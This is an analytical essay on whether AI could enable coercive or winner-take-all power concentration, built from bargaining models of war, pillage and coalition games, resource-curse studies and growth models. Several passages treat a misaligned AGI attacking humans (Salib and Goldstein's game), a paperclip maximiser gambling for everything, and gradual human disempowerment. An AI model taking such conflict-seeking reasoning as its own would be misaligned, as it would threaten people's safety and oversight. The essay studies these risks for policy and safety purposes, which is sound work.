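In the middle row, for waiting to be worthwhile, the declining side needs to receive a little under a quarter of what peace saves in later periods. A court or an alliance that could guarantee that share would prevent the war.

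Powell's general condition is that bargaining breaks down when power shifts by more, within one period, than the sides would save by staying at peace, so the speed of the shift matters as well as its size. Suppose again that war destroys 20% of the resource, but the declining side's chance of winning falls by 5 percentage points a period, taking eight periods to go from 50% to 10%. In this case the declining side does better by waiting than by fighting, whichever side sets the later terms.

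This condition is important for AI because power might shift very quickly. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI is artificial superintelligence) includes the argument that a small lead could grow rapidly once one side automates AI research. A follower who believed this would have a reason to attack early even if the leader had no hostile plans. Fearon stresses that the declining side in his model fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, rather than a future attack. He interprets the 1991 war over Kuwait this way, as an attempt to stop Iraq from gaining control of so much oil that it could bargain much harder with the United States.

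The model therefore supports the claim that AI could lead to violence, but the side that is falling behind is the one that attacks. A successful attack would stop the leader from taking everything, so this mechanism works against winner-take-all. Fearon's and Powell's models predict that rising states will not go to war, since they gain by waiting. Monteiro and Debs (2018) object in *An Economic Theory of War* that Germany and Japan were rising states and went to war in the Second World War. The models may therefore underestimate the danger of an attack by the leader.

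A rising side can sometimes avert an attack by giving away part of its new strength. Fearon notes that European states that gained territory were expected to let others make compensating gains, and sometimes did. An AI leader could share its models or sell chips to its rival. This might prevent a war and slow concentration, but the leader would have to give up part of its lead without knowing whether the rival would otherwise have attacked.

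### When the resource is also a source of power

Control of a disputed resource may determine who would win the next dispute. In 1939 Stalin demanded that Finland give up some small islands, which he seems to have thought necessary for defending Leningrad. Fearon writes that the Finns refused largely because they expected Stalin to use the islands to press for more, and the refusal led to a war that both sides had wanted to avoid.

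Chips have the same property, because a state that gives them up weakens its position in the next negotiation. But Powell describes later work by Fearon in which one side concedes a little at a time and the two never fight, as long as each small concession changes the chance of victory only slightly. When war destroys a fraction *d* of the resource, Powell finds that war becomes certain only if a concession shifts that chance by at least *d*/(1 − *d*). That is 25 percentage points if war destroys 20% of the resource, and 100 points if it destroys half.

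Rivals can transfer chips a few thousand at a time, so chips may be easier to bargain over than a mountain pass, which only one side can hold. It would be dangerous if one more shipment took a side past a threshold, perhaps the number of chips needed to automate AI research, and greatly increased its power.

Even a stable balance can lead to war if it is expensive to maintain. In 1953, President Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war or to dictatorship. Suppose each side owns half of Powell's resource but has to spend 0.15 units a period on defence. Peace is then worth 0.35 × 10 = 3.5 to each of them. Suppose also that a war would destroy 20% of the resource, and that the winner would take the rest and no longer need to defend it. If each side has an even chance of winning, war is worth 0.5 × 0.8 × 10 = 4 to each, which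 is more than peace. AI would weaken this motive for war if it made defence cheaper, but an AI arms race would strengthen it.

### When a resource is running out

*A Dynamic Theory of Resource Wars* (Acemoglu, Golosov and colleagues, 2012) studies a country that buys an exhaustible resource, such as oil, from another country but could also invade and take what is left. The more the buyer has armed, the more of the remaining resource it captures, and the war destroys the rest.

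A country's incentive to invade for a resource depends on the elasticity of demand, which is the percentage by which buyers cut their purchases when the price rises by 1%. If the elasticity is 0.5, halving the supply quadruples the price, so the total value of the supply doubles. If the elasticity is 2, the price rises by only about 41% and the total value falls by about 29%. Scarcity therefore raises the incentive to seize the resource when the elasticity is below 1 and lowers it when the elasticity is above 1. Acemoglu and colleagues cite studies that estimate the elasticity for oil at between 0.01 and 0.1 in the short run and higher, but still below 1, in the long run.

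Competition among sellers can bring war sooner. Each oil firm is too small to affect the price, so it ignores how its own pumping makes the remaining oil more attractive to an invader. Firms that expect an invasion also pump faster, because they will lose whatever is still in the ground, and this brings the invasion forward. If the buyer is strong enough and nothing limits the speed of extraction, war happens immediately. A government that controls the oil can sometimes prevent this by pumping more slowly. But it cannot commit to future prices, so the buyer has to stay armed to get good terms, and the cost of staying armed may lead to a war that a competitive market would have avoided.

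Seizing a resource can be very profitable. Chile fought Bolivia and Peru over guano deposits from 1879 to 1884, and Acemoglu and colleagues report that winning increased Chile's treasury by 900%. The war involved both coercion and concentration, although one war between neighbours is far from winner-take-all.

The theory applies better to fuels and ores than to chips, which factories keep producing, or to land, which people do not use up. AI could make demand for a rare mineral more elastic, and seizure less attractive, by inventing good substitutes for it. But if data centres depended on a mineral that nothing could replace, demand would be less elastic and the danger of seizure would grow as the mineral ran out.

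### Sabotage in the race for AGI

If a state feared a rival's AI, it could try to damage that AI without starting a full war. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) think this threat might keep the peace, and propose a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Under it, rivals respond to any state's aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI with preventive sabotage. If each state expects this response, it has less reason to make the bid, and no state gains a monopoly.

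*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, replies that the threat is not credible because neither the United States nor China can carry it out without nuclear weapons. In the 20% example from Powell's model, war becomes unavoidable whenever it destroys less than about 24% of the resource. This suggests a different concern, that sabotage would deter everyone less if it took few resources and did little lasting damage, because a declining side would then have more to gain from using it.

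*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a RAND paper, examines the rivalry between the United States and China. Root's first model is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by acting against the other, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither did. Cooperation gives the highest economic growth, but if the game is played only once, the equilibrium is mutual sabotage. Root then adds repeated play, the option of a pre-emptive strike, and "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might make possible. All three increase the incentive to compete.

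The result for repeated play is surprising because repetition often helps people cooperate by letting them punish cheating later. But repetition can fail to help when, as in Fearon's gunslinger example, the first betrayal kills the player who would have punished it.

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, accepts that a nuclear arms race is a prisoner's dilemma but denies that the race for AI has the same payoffs. One reason the payoffs might differ is that a hurried AI project could harm the country that wins. Suppose each state gets 3 if both hold back, 1 if both sabotage and race, 5 if only it does so, and 0 if only its rival does. If racing brings a more than 40% chance of a disaster that leaves both with nothing, the expected payoff from doing so alone falls below 3. Each state then prefers to hold back as long as it expects the other to do the same.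 Root reaches a compatible result when he adds shared dangers, such as misuse and loss of control, which could create conditions for cooperation.

*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers from Perry World House, discusses how the race for AGI relates to nuclear weapons, among other subjects. If nuclear powers could still destroy one another after AGI arrived, a war between them would be so destructive that even a rapidly declining state would usually prefer to wait, as in the 80% row of the table. The leading state could still dominate markets or small countries, but taking everything from another nuclear power by force would be close to suicidal.

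None of these games shows who would end up with the resources. Mutual sabotage is coercive and wasteful, but it could leave both sides about equally strong.

### Trade with AI systems

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein apply the prisoner's dilemma to humans and an AGI whose goals differ from human goals. Each side can attack the other or leave it alone. If neither attacks, each gets a payoff of 3,000. If both attack, each gets 1,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Each side does better by attacking whatever the other does, so conflict is the default.

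Salib and Goldstein propose changing both sides' incentives by giving AIs the right to own property, make contracts and sue for damages. They think a ban on harming AIs would do much less, because it would give neither side much to lose from a conflict. If AIs had economic rights, they and humans could make many small deals over a long time, and an attack by either side would end that trade.

In their example, trade makes peace possible but not certain. If future trade is worth an extra 3,000 to each side, peace is worth 6,000. Attacking a peaceful partner still yields 5,000, so it is no longer the better choice. But if the other side is going to attack, attacking first or at the same time is still better than doing nothing. Each side will therefore hold back only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do so.

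The argument applies best to an AI that is strong enough to be useful but not strong enough to win a conflict easily. As its strength grows, it has more to gain from an attack and less need for anything humans sell. Economic rights would also remove an obstacle to concentration, which is that an AI starts with no legal title to anything. An AI that could own property might acquire land and energy peacefully by outbidding everyone else.

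Trade between states does not always reduce the incentive to arm. Acemoglu and colleagues mention work by Garfinkel, Skaperdas and Syropoulos in which free trade can increase arming so much that countries would be better off not trading.

The economic case for trade with much more capable AIs relies on comparative advantage. Suppose an AI can write 100 reports or do 50 repairs in an hour, while a person can write one report or do two repairs. The AI is better at both tasks, but it could write two reports in the time it takes to do one repair, while the person could write only half a report in the time a repair takes them. If they exchange one repair for one report, the person gets two reports for an hour's work instead of one, and the AI gives up only one report per repair instead of two. The AI therefore gains by trading for some work that it could do faster itself.

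This shows that both sides gain from the exchange, but not that the person earns enough to live on. The example also assumes that AI hours are scarce. If people can run as many copies of the AI as they have chips and electricity for, an employer will pay a person no more than it costs to have a copy do the same job.

Suppose the land needed to feed one person could instead hold solar panels that power machines able to do the work of 1,000 people. If the other costs of running the machines take up 90% of what they earn, the land is still worth the wages of 100 people to the machines' owners. A worker with no land could have a job and gain from every trade, yet afford only a hundredth of the plot, while a worker who owned the plot would be rich whatever happened to wages. Comparative advantage is consistent with both outcomes because it describes the gains from trade whoever owns the resources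 at the start. In this example, trade would concentrate resources and leave the landless worker far worse off without any coercion by the AI.

These figures could change if customers prefer human work for its own sake, if AI makes food with much less land, or if a government taxes the owners and pays everyone an income. But comparative advantage doesn't guarantee any of these.

### Whether abundance weakens the motive to fight

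The engineer Eric Drexler argues that rivals will have less reason to fight if AI greatly increases the resources they can divide. In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, he notes that a 50% increase in total resources would still leave each side strongly tempted to take most of them. But if the total became 1,000 times as large, either side could become enormously richer with only half. The difference between getting 50% and 90% would seem small to them today, and they could lose everything in a war.

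Whether an offer to divide resources prevents an attack depends on how quickly extra resources lose their value to the potential attacker. Suppose attacking gives it an 80% chance of taking everything and a 20% chance of ending up with nothing, but it can have half for certain if it doesn't attack. Let *R* be the total. If the potential attacker values an amount *x* at √*x*, an attack is worth 0.8√*R* and half the resources are worth about 0.71√*R*, so it attacks whatever the total. If it values *x* at *x*/(1 + *x*), which stays below 1 however large *x* becomes, it attacks when *R* is below 3 and accepts half when *R* is above 3.

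| Value placed on an amount *R* | Total resources | Value of attacking | Value of a certain half | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| √*R* | 1 | 0.80 | 0.71 | Attack |
| √*R* | 1,000 | 25.3 | 22.4 | Attack |
| *R*/(1 + *R*) | 1 | 0.40 | 0.33 | Attack |
| *R*/(1 + *R*) | 1,000 | 0.80 | 1.00 | Settle |

The switch in the second case comes at a total of 3. Diminishing returns alone are not enough for Drexler's argument, since √*R* has them too. The argument holds only if a side is close to having all it wants.

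He accepts part of this point in a footnote. With logarithmic utility, doubling an income of $100,000 is worth as much as doubling $100 million, so growth in the total would not make a larger share less attractive. He replies that most people would care far more about the first doubling, and that what matters is how the options look from a person's present position. The argument also requires a single choice about a huge increase. If resources grow gradually and the sides bargain again at each stage, they may get used to their new wealth and want more.

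If the stronger side values resources at √*R*, it rejects half but would accept any guaranteed share above 64% instead of fighting. This is Fearon's bargaining range again, so the stronger side's appetite may lead to an unequal settlement instead of a war. If it values resources at *R*/(1 + *R*) and the total is 1,000, it would accept as little as 0.4% of the resources to avoid the gamble. Abundance could therefore make both war and concentration less likely, but only if the stronger side's wants are nearly satisfied.

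Abundance does not remove the commitment problem. If both sides in Powell's example value resources in proportion to their amount, a resource 1,000 times as large makes war worth 4,000 to the declining side and waiting worth at most 3,520, so it still attacks. If they instead value each period's amount *R* at *R*/(1 + *R*), war is worth about 5 and waiting is worth between 1.9 and almost 10, depending on how generous the rising side is later. The rising side could now be very generous at little loss to itself, but the declining side still has to trust that it will be.

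The argument is least convincing for the resource holders that people worry about most. A paperclip maximiser would prefer an 80% chance of getting everything to a guaranteed half, however large the total. Drexler also acknowledges that the desire for power over others remains a problem, because one person can't have more of such power without someone else having less.

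## Whether coalitions and property law can restrain the strongest holder

When there are only two rivals, the weaker one has no potential allies. With three or more, the weaker ones can combine against the strongest, and one that has not yet been attacked may join them because it expects to be next.

### When wealth is power

*Pillage and property* (Jordan 2006) models a society without law as a "pillage game", in which any group can always rob a less powerful group without losing anything. Total wealth is fixed. In one version, a group's power equals the total wealth of its members.

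In *Spatial Pillage Game*, Jung (2008) restates the main result that a division is stable only if each party holds everything, a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on, or nothing. A robbery can turn any other division into one of these, but it can't turn one of these into another.

Suppose A owns half of everything, B and C own a quarter each, and strength is proportional to wealth. A could rob B if C stood aside, but A would then own three quarters and could take C's quarter as well. C therefore sides with B, which makes the two sides equally strong, and the robbery fails. A can't win C over with part of the loot, because A gains only if it ends up with more than half, and it could then rob C later. B and C can't rob A, since together they only match its strength, and neither is strong enough to rob the other alone, so the division lasts even though no law protects it.

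| Starting division (%) | Stable? | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 50, 25, 25 | Yes | Nothing changes |
| 33⅓, 33⅓, 33⅓ | No | Two rob the third and hold half each |
| 40, 30, 30 | No | Any two rob the third and hold half each |
| 60, 20, 20 | No | The leader takes everything |
| 100, 0, 0 | Yes | Nothing changes |

To win outright, the leader has to be stronger than all the others combined. A leader with 60% of the total strength takes everything. Below half, being the strongest gives a leader no special protection, so one with 40% may lose everything.

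This balance is very delicate. If A's property grows by 4% while B's and C's stay the same, A's share rises from 50% to about 51%, and A can take the rest. Real robbery takes effort and can fail, which leaves some margin. If attackers needed one and a half times the defenders' power, A would have to own more than 60%. But AI might make some holders' property grow much faster than others', and then this margin would not last long. *Power and efficiency in production pillage games* (Jordan, 2009) finds that the balance of power is typically too delicate to support every efficient division, although a broader idea of stability often can.

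C also has to foresee that if it stands aside, A can take everything in two steps. Jung criticises some other theories of coalitions because they concentrate on the robbers' foresight and may overlook that of their victims. He also finds that the same divisions remain stable when allies have to gather in one place before they can combine their power, provided everyone has foresight. But foresight requires information, and C can't judge the danger if A hides how much computing power it has or what its AI can do.

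### When the winners split again

A coalition can also leave others behind without robbing them. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), the AI researcher Tom Davidson argues that a trading bloc with more than half of world output might outgrow everyone outside it. He discusses the objection that this would set a dangerous precedent. If 51 of 100 equal parties can shut out the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later shut out the other 25, and so on. Parties that foresee this might prefer that no group ever starts.

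Davidson gives four reasons why this fear may not deter them. The simplest is that some parties will take the risk, as people who stage coups do. Suppose each party starts with 1% of output, so that each of the 51 winners gets about 2%. If the splitting continues until one party has everything, and each of the 51 is equally likely to be that party, their average share is still about 2%, so a party that cares only about its average share should join. A party that values a share *x* at √*x* should refuse, because its original 1% is worth 0.1 to it and a 1 in 51 chance of everything is worth only about 0.02. The precedent therefore deters cautious parties, but not an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible.

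A shared ideology might also hold the winners together, since a smaller group within the bloc may have no equally strong cause to unite around. Davidson finds this reason especially compelling, but the historical record is mixed. The Bolsheviks shared an ideology, but Stalin still had several of Lenin's closest colleagues shot. An alliance of democracies might do better because its members are used to settling disputes by law, though that would be due as much to their institutions as to their beliefs.

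The members might instead use AI to make binding promises never to split. This would solve the commitment problem. But if such promises were available early enough, all 100 parties could use them to rule out the initial exclusion. The technology helps the 51 only if they can make binding promises to each other while the other 49 can't take part.

Davidson's other favoured reason is that the winner might be a single country, whose government could stop part of its economy from breaking away. This is a convincing argument against a breakaway, but people within the country could still compete for control of the government, and the government's strength would make it more valuable to control. Whoever won would control the whole economy without having to outgrow anyone.

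### Which ruling coalitions last

A coalition need not keep splitting until only one party is left. *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2008) models a society in which each person has a fixed amount of power. Any group with more than half of the remaining power can permanently exclude everyone else, and nobody can make a binding promise not to do so later. A coalition lasts if no group within it could exclude the others and then stay together itself.

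Suppose four people have powers of 3, 4, 5 and 10. The strongest has less than half of the total and needs allies. But the strongest would have more power than any one or two allies combined and could exclude them later, so they have good reason to refuse. The other three have a combined power of 12, which is enough to exclude the strongest. They then stay together, because if two of them excluded the third, the stronger of the two could exclude the weaker. The strongest person therefore loses everything with a power of 10, but would take everything with a power of 13, which is more than the other three have combined.

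This changes Davidson's example. If 100 parties have almost equal power, the only stable coalitions have 1, 3, 7, 15, 31 or 63 members. A coalition of 51 is unstable because 31 of its members could exclude the other 20 and then stay together. A coalition of 63 is stable because the next stable size down, 31, is less than half of 63. The model therefore predicts that 63 parties will exclude the other 37, and that fear of the precedent will then keep them from excluding anyone else, which prevents winner-take-all.

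The prediction depends on power staying almost equal. If AI made one of the 63 stronger than the other 62 combined, it could exclude them all. The others would have reason to act before it became that strong, much like the declining state in Powell's model of war. So coalitions give more reason to doubt winner-take-all than to doubt coercion, because they may restrain the leader by attacking it.

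### Strength that does not come from property

In the wealth-is-power game, someone who owns nothing has no strength, but in real societies people without property can riot, strike, vote or refuse to fire on a crowd. *Sufficient conditions for unique stable sets in three agent pillage games* (Rowat and Kerber, 2014) describes another version of Jordan's game that allows for this by having each member add their wealth plus a fixed amount *v* to a group's power.

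If all the wealth in a society of *n* people counts as 1 unit of power and each person's own strength counts as *v*, someone who owns everything has power 1 + *v*, and everyone else together has (*n* − 1)*v*. The others can overthrow the owner if *v* is greater than 1/(*n* − 2). In a society of 1,002 people, *v* only has to exceed a thousandth if all the others join in. If only 100 do, *v* has to be about ten times as large.

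AI could reduce *v* by letting wealth buy guards, workers and administrators that never refuse an order. As *v* approaches zero, power in the game comes to depend only on property. Rowat and Kerber show that when power depends only on a group's size and wealth, if at least one division of property is safe from challenge, then one person owning everything is safe too.

*The Political Economics of Non-democracy* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) lists palace coups, the breakdown of the ruler's supporting coalition, mass protests and revolutions among the threats dictators face. It also explains why dictators often choose loyal people over competent ones for jobs that require competence. With an AI that was both competent and obedient, a dictator would not have to choose between loyalty and competence. Machines that replaced the palace guard could not stage a coup unless someone else gained control of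 them or they had goals of their own.

### The resource curse and the intelligence curse

The closest existing comparison is with governments that depend on resource rents, meaning income from oil or minerals beyond the cost of extraction. Such governments may need their citizens less than governments that depend on taxes do. Suppose a government collects 80 units a year from taxes on work and 20 from oil. A general strike could cost it four fifths of its income. If oil brought in 320 instead, the same strike would cost it only a fifth, and it could use the extra money to buy off the strikers or hire more police.

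In their essay series *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue that governments and companies could have less reason to invest in people if AGI produces most of their income. They propose preventing AI catastrophes without centralised control, spreading AI widely, and strengthening democratic institutions.

AI could more directly weaken a government's incentive to invest in people than oil does. Suppose educating a child costs the government 10 units and raises the child's later output by 40 units, 30% of which the government collects in tax. The government gets back 12 units, so even a selfish ruler would pay for the education. Oil income alone doesn't change this calculation. But if competition from AI cuts the extra output to 20 units, the government gets back only 6, and a selfish ruler would stop paying.

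*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) applies related reasoning to the economy, culture and the state. These systems serve human interests partly because they need people to work in them, buy from them and support them. If AI takes over those roles, people may lose influence in all three, and a loss in one can speed up losses in the others. For example, companies that no longer need workers could use their profits to lobby for laws that make workers' interests matter even less. This would not require anyone to plan a takeover. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) similarly treats concentration of power as a risk that can arise without any single AI system behaving badly.

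An intelligence curse could leave a small group of people rich and secure while everyone else loses influence. Gradual disempowerment could leave no human in control, even if thousands of companies were still competing. The gradual disempowerment argument is therefore more about lost power and welfare than about winner-take-all concentration.

### What studies of the resource curse found

*Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) examined 113 states between 1971 and 1997 and found that oil exports were strongly associated with authoritarian rule, and not only in the Middle East. It found at least limited support for the ideas that oil-rich governments use low taxes and handouts to reduce pressure for democracy and that they spend more on repression.

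Haber and Menaldo (2011) questioned whether oil was the cause, because whatever kept a country from developing other industries may have made it both dependent on oil and less democratic. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, they followed individual countries over much longer periods and found that greater reliance on resources was not associated with more authoritarian rule. Many of their results even suggested a benefit. Andersen and Ross (2014) replied in *The Big Oil Change* that the harmful effect appeared only after the 1970s, when many governments in developing countries took control of oil income that had mostly gone to foreign companies.

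If Andersen and Ross are right, who receives the income matters a great deal. AI profits go first to private companies, many of them based in democracies. A government that taxes those companies may come to depend on them, but its position differs from that of a ruler who owns the oil wells.

There is only weak evidence that a "resource curse" slows economic growth. *Natural Resources and Economic Growth* (Havranek, Horvath and Zeynalov, 2016) reviewed 605 estimates from 43 studies. About 40% of the papers found a negative effect, 40% found no effect and 20% found a positive one. After adjusting for differences in method and for journals' tendency to publish striking results, the review found weak overall support for the curse.

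Institutions explain some of the disagreement. Mehlum, Moene and Torvik (2006), in *Institutions and the Resource Curse*, found that resources reduced growth where institutions rewarded people for grabbing wealth, but not where they rewarded people for producing it. Gibaud and Weibull (2017), in *A Model of Wealth Accumulation*, model pairs of people who come across productive opportunities and can either cooperate or fight over them. In their model, national wealth does not always rise with natural resources.

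Norway was a well-established democracy before it found large oil fields in 1969, and it remained one. This is encouraging for democracies that lead in AI, but Norway's government still needed people to work, pay taxes and serve in the army. No country has yet shown whether strong institutions survive when the state needs almost nothing from its citizens.

Qatar comes closer in some respects. Migrants make up more than nine tenths of its workforce, so most production does not depend on citizens' labour. Yet citizens are among the richest people in the world, though a royal family holds most political power. Migrants have fewer rights, although the economy could not run without them. So economic usefulness does not guarantee rights, and people whose labour isn't needed may still live well. But Qatar has only a few hundred thousand citizens to support, and it depends on foreign allies for much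 of its security.

### Why owners might keep enforcing property

Even if nobody needed human labour, powerful people would still have reasons to uphold property law. Bates, Greif and Singh (2001) argue in *Organizing Violence* that force can be socially productive when people use it to defend property, because secure owners have more reason to produce. An AI company would be reluctant to spend billions on a data centre if the government could seize it at any time. Its rivals would have reason to object if it started seizing other people's assets, since theirs could be next.

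Protecting property is a public good, because everyone benefits whether or not they contribute. Boyce and Bruner (2009) find that in a society without government, nobody contributes voluntarily. A king who taxes everyone can end the conflict over property, but has an incentive to keep the surplus.

Concentrated ownership could make enforcement easier to fund. Suppose a court system costs 10 units and protects 50 units of value. With 100 equal owners, each gains only half a unit, so none would pay for it alone. An owner with 60% of the property gains 30 units and would pay the whole cost. But that owner would also be in a good position to choose the judges, so property law might survive without restraining the person who most needs to be restrained.

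Coalitions may also do little for small owners. If the leader robs a company that owns a quarter of the world's chips, other companies have a strong reason to step in because the balance of power changes, but taking one family's house hardly affects that balance. The family has to rely on a rule that protects everyone, and governments have sometimes denied one group that protection. In 1972 Idi Amin expelled most of Uganda's Asian population, and his government seized their businesses. The expulsion and seizures badly damaged the economy, but Amin stayed in power until 1979.

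However, a good reply to the claim that people are safe only while others need their work is that the need for labour has often been a reason to coerce people, as under slavery and serfdom. In *Southern Paternalism and the American Welfare State* (1999), Alston and Ferrie argue that landowners in the American South opposed federal welfare programmes partly because they wanted farm workers to stay dependent on them. Their opposition weakened once machines could pick cotton. Falling demand for farm labour therefore helped remove an obstacle to welfare, but those workers could move to other jobs, which might not exist after AGI.

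Secure property rights would limit seizure by force but not concentration through trade, and they would protect a fortune as firmly as a family's house. People who own nothing would need some other source of income, such as payments funded by taxes on capital or land.

Researchers could test what protects ordinary people by comparing governments that get a growing share of their revenue from AI companies with similar governments that still rely on taxes on wages. If the protection comes from the need for labour, the governments with AI revenue should gradually spend less on education and respond less to voters, even where courts and elections worked well before. If owners' interest in secure property is enough, small owners should remain safe as wages fall, but people without property might not. Compulsory purchases of land for data centres and power lines could provide an early test. If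 the law still protects everyone, small owners should receive as large a fraction of market value as large companies do, even where the government no longer depends on taxes from their work.

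## How an early lead in AI grows or fades

Courts and coalitions may stop the strongest holder from taking what others own, but they don't stop its economy from growing faster than theirs. As long as all economies grow at the same percentage rate, their shares of world output stay the same. If one country's output is eight times another's and both grow by 3% a year, the first will still be eight times as large in a century. Davidson argues in his essay for Forethought that AGI could end this stability. One country might then produce more than 99% of world output without attacking anyone.

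### Growth that depends on size

A country today can't quickly turn extra output into extra workers, because people take about twenty years to grow up. With AGI, it could build chips and robots to do the work. More output would buy more labour, which would produce more output, so growth would speed up as the economy got larger. This is superexponential growth, and Davidson illustrates it with the equation

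*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*)

Here *Y*₀ is the economy's starting size, *t* is time, and *k* is a constant. The growth rate at any moment is *k* times the economy's current size, so an economy twice as large has twice the growth rate. Suppose *k* is 0.01, a leader starts at size 2 and a follower at size 1, and the two neither trade nor copy each other.

| Time | Leader's output | Follower's output | Leader's share (%) | Leader's growth rate (% per period) |
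|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 67 | 2 |
| 20 | 3.3 | 1.25 | 73 | 3.3 |
| 40 | 10 | 1.67 | 86 | 10 |
| 49 | 100 | 1.96 | 98 | 100 |

The follower grows throughout and has almost doubled its output by the end. Nobody has coerced it, but its share has fallen from a third to 2%. The formula can't hold for much longer, because it gives the leader infinite output at *t* = 50, and real growth would run into physical limits first.

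The follower reaches the leader's starting size at *t* = 50 and is always exactly 50 periods behind, but the leader's economy grows by more and more in each successive 50 periods. In Davidson's example, a country whose economy is 50% larger than its rival's is about 14 years ahead if both grow at 3% a year. If growth later speeds up until output doubles every two years, a 14-year lead amounts to seven doublings, so the leader's economy is 128 times as large as its rival's.

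The argument that accelerating growth concentrates output holds only if the benefits of growth stay mostly within the country that produces them. If each economy's growth rate depended on the size of the world economy instead of its own, both would speed up together and their shares would stay at 67% and 33%.

Davidson's argument also depends on growth becoming very fast, and he acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed it up much. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives a reason to think they may be wrong. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the cognitive labour of AI systems is growing more than 500 times faster. Once AI labour rivals human research effort, total research effort would grow much faster than it does now. But the paper predicts less acceleration in fields that depend on slow or expensive experiments. It is therefore better evidence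 for rapid growth in ideas than in factories, and Davidson's argument depends on both.

### Trade and the need for a majority

If two countries trade extensively, the growth of each depends on their combined economy. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so it could not outgrow the world alone. The other countries could trade with one another and outgrow it. Davidson's argument therefore requires a country or bloc with more than half of world output.

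He doubts that the United States could reach half just by bargaining hard. If it refused to trade, its share would shrink, so its threat to walk away would be weak. An obvious compromise would be to divide the gains so that each country's share stayed the same.

A lead in AI might, however, raise a country's share of world output above half. Britain's share rose from about 1% in 1500 to 8% in 1900. If the ratio of American output to everyone else's also rose eightfold, from 1:3 to 8:3, the United States would produce 73% of world output. The same increase would take China from 1:4 to 8:4, or 67%. Britain's rise shows that technology can greatly change a country's relative size, but it is weak evidence that a lead in AI would give one country a majority. The rise took four centuries, and because Britain started with such a small share, it still produced less than a tenth of world output at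 the end.

A bloc of countries could reach a majority of world output sooner than a single country. Davidson puts the United States at about 25% of world output, the European Union at 15%, Japan at 4%, the United Kingdom at 3%, Canada at 2% and Australia at 1.5%. These add up to 50.5%, so the bloc would lose its majority if Canada left. A majority this small would also widen slowly. Under Davidson's equation, the bloc's economy would have to grow about fiftyfold to produce two thirds of world output, and about 400-fold to produce 90%. The leader in the table, which starts with two thirds, needs only eightfold growth to reach 90%. Outsiders would therefore have plenty of time to win over one of the bloc's members, even if no member feared that others would later exclude it.

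### Doing without the rest of the world

No country makes everything it needs. The most advanced chips depend on lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML. If the United States cut off trade, it would have to rediscover what ASML has learned before it could make more of these machines.

Davidson thinks a leader could accept this loss. Suppose a sudden end to trade cut every country's output to a third. A country that had produced more than half of the world's output would still do so, and it would still be growing faster than the others. It could use the threat of ending trade to negotiate a deal that preserved its lead, or withdraw from trade gradually so that its output never fell. An economy whose output was already doubling every year could recover from the sudden drop in about 19 months, whereas recovery at 3% annual growth would take 37 years.

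This reply holds only if the leader and the other countries lose the same proportion of their output. If the leader starts with 55% of world output and its output falls to a third, while the other countries' output falls only to half, the leader ends up with 45% and loses its majority. The reply also holds only once growth is very fast. Before then, a leader that still needed foreign machines to make its chips might lose too much by cutting itself off.

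### Whether rivals can copy fast enough

Davidson takes diffusion more seriously than any other objection. Copying a technology is usually easier than inventing it, and Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for parts of the twentieth century by adopting existing technology. AI has spread in a similar way. The Chinese developer DeepSeek built its R1 model partly on training techniques from American companies. When OpenAI announced its o1 model, it published a graph showing that performance improved as the model used more computation to answer. Davidson thinks the graph alone made similar systems much easier to reproduce. Customers who buy access to an AI can also train other models on its output, and anyone who obtains a robot can take it apart to learn how it works.

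A government could try to stop such sales, but it would make its own country poorer in the short run and lose business to foreign competitors. Private companies have little reason to help. When an American company sells a new machine to a German one, both may profit, but other German companies also learn from the machine, and most of the harm from America's shrinking lead doesn't fall on the seller. Davidson doubts that the United States would make the necessary effort under normal politics. He thinks the effort would be more likely if a small group seized power and used obedient AI to run the government, or if the United States and its allies set out to exclude authoritarian countries. Export controls on AI chips are already a step towards excluding them.

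He also expects AI to make diffusion hard to prevent, because its cognitive work will be worth most when combined with workers, factories and raw materials, most of which are outside the United States. For example, American AI systems might tell German workers how to build robots in existing German factories, and those robots would then build the next generation there. A company with a monopoly on the best AI could charge nearly the full value of its advice, while competition between several companies might leave most of the gains with the German factory owners. Either way, the robots would be in Germany, which could tax them and learn how they worked.

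But rivals might copy too slowly to catch up. If AI made research 100 times faster, a six-month lead would equal 50 years of progress at the old speed. Human engineers would still need about as long as they do now to take apart and understand a new product, which would be obsolete before they finished. Spying might also get harder, because few people would know the leader's secrets. On this view, a lead of months could be enough for the leader to outgrow the rest of the world.

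This is a good argument if the leader alone has powerful AI. If the follower's AI is nearly as good, it can speed up copying as well as invention, and a copier starts with more clues than an inventor. Progress in AI software will also slow eventually. The follower might then catch up in AI while both countries still had years of factory-building ahead.

The length of a delay matters less than how many times output doubles during it. Suppose two economies start at the same size and follow the same growth path, but one starts later. The leader's output is then 2^n times the follower's, where n is the delay divided by the doubling time.

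| Time for output to double | Leader's share if follower is 6 months behind (%) | Leader's share if follower is 2 years behind (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 years | 50.3 | 51.2 |
| 1 year | 59 | 80 |
| 3 months | 80 | 99.6 |
| 1 month | 98.5 | over 99.99 |

Davidson thinks output might eventually double within weeks, but he estimates that just after AGI, physical capital would take about a year to double. At that rate, a six-month delay would leave the follower with 41% of output, which is far from winner-take-all. He is unsure whether diffusion would stop the United States, or a bloc it led, from reaching more than 90% of output.

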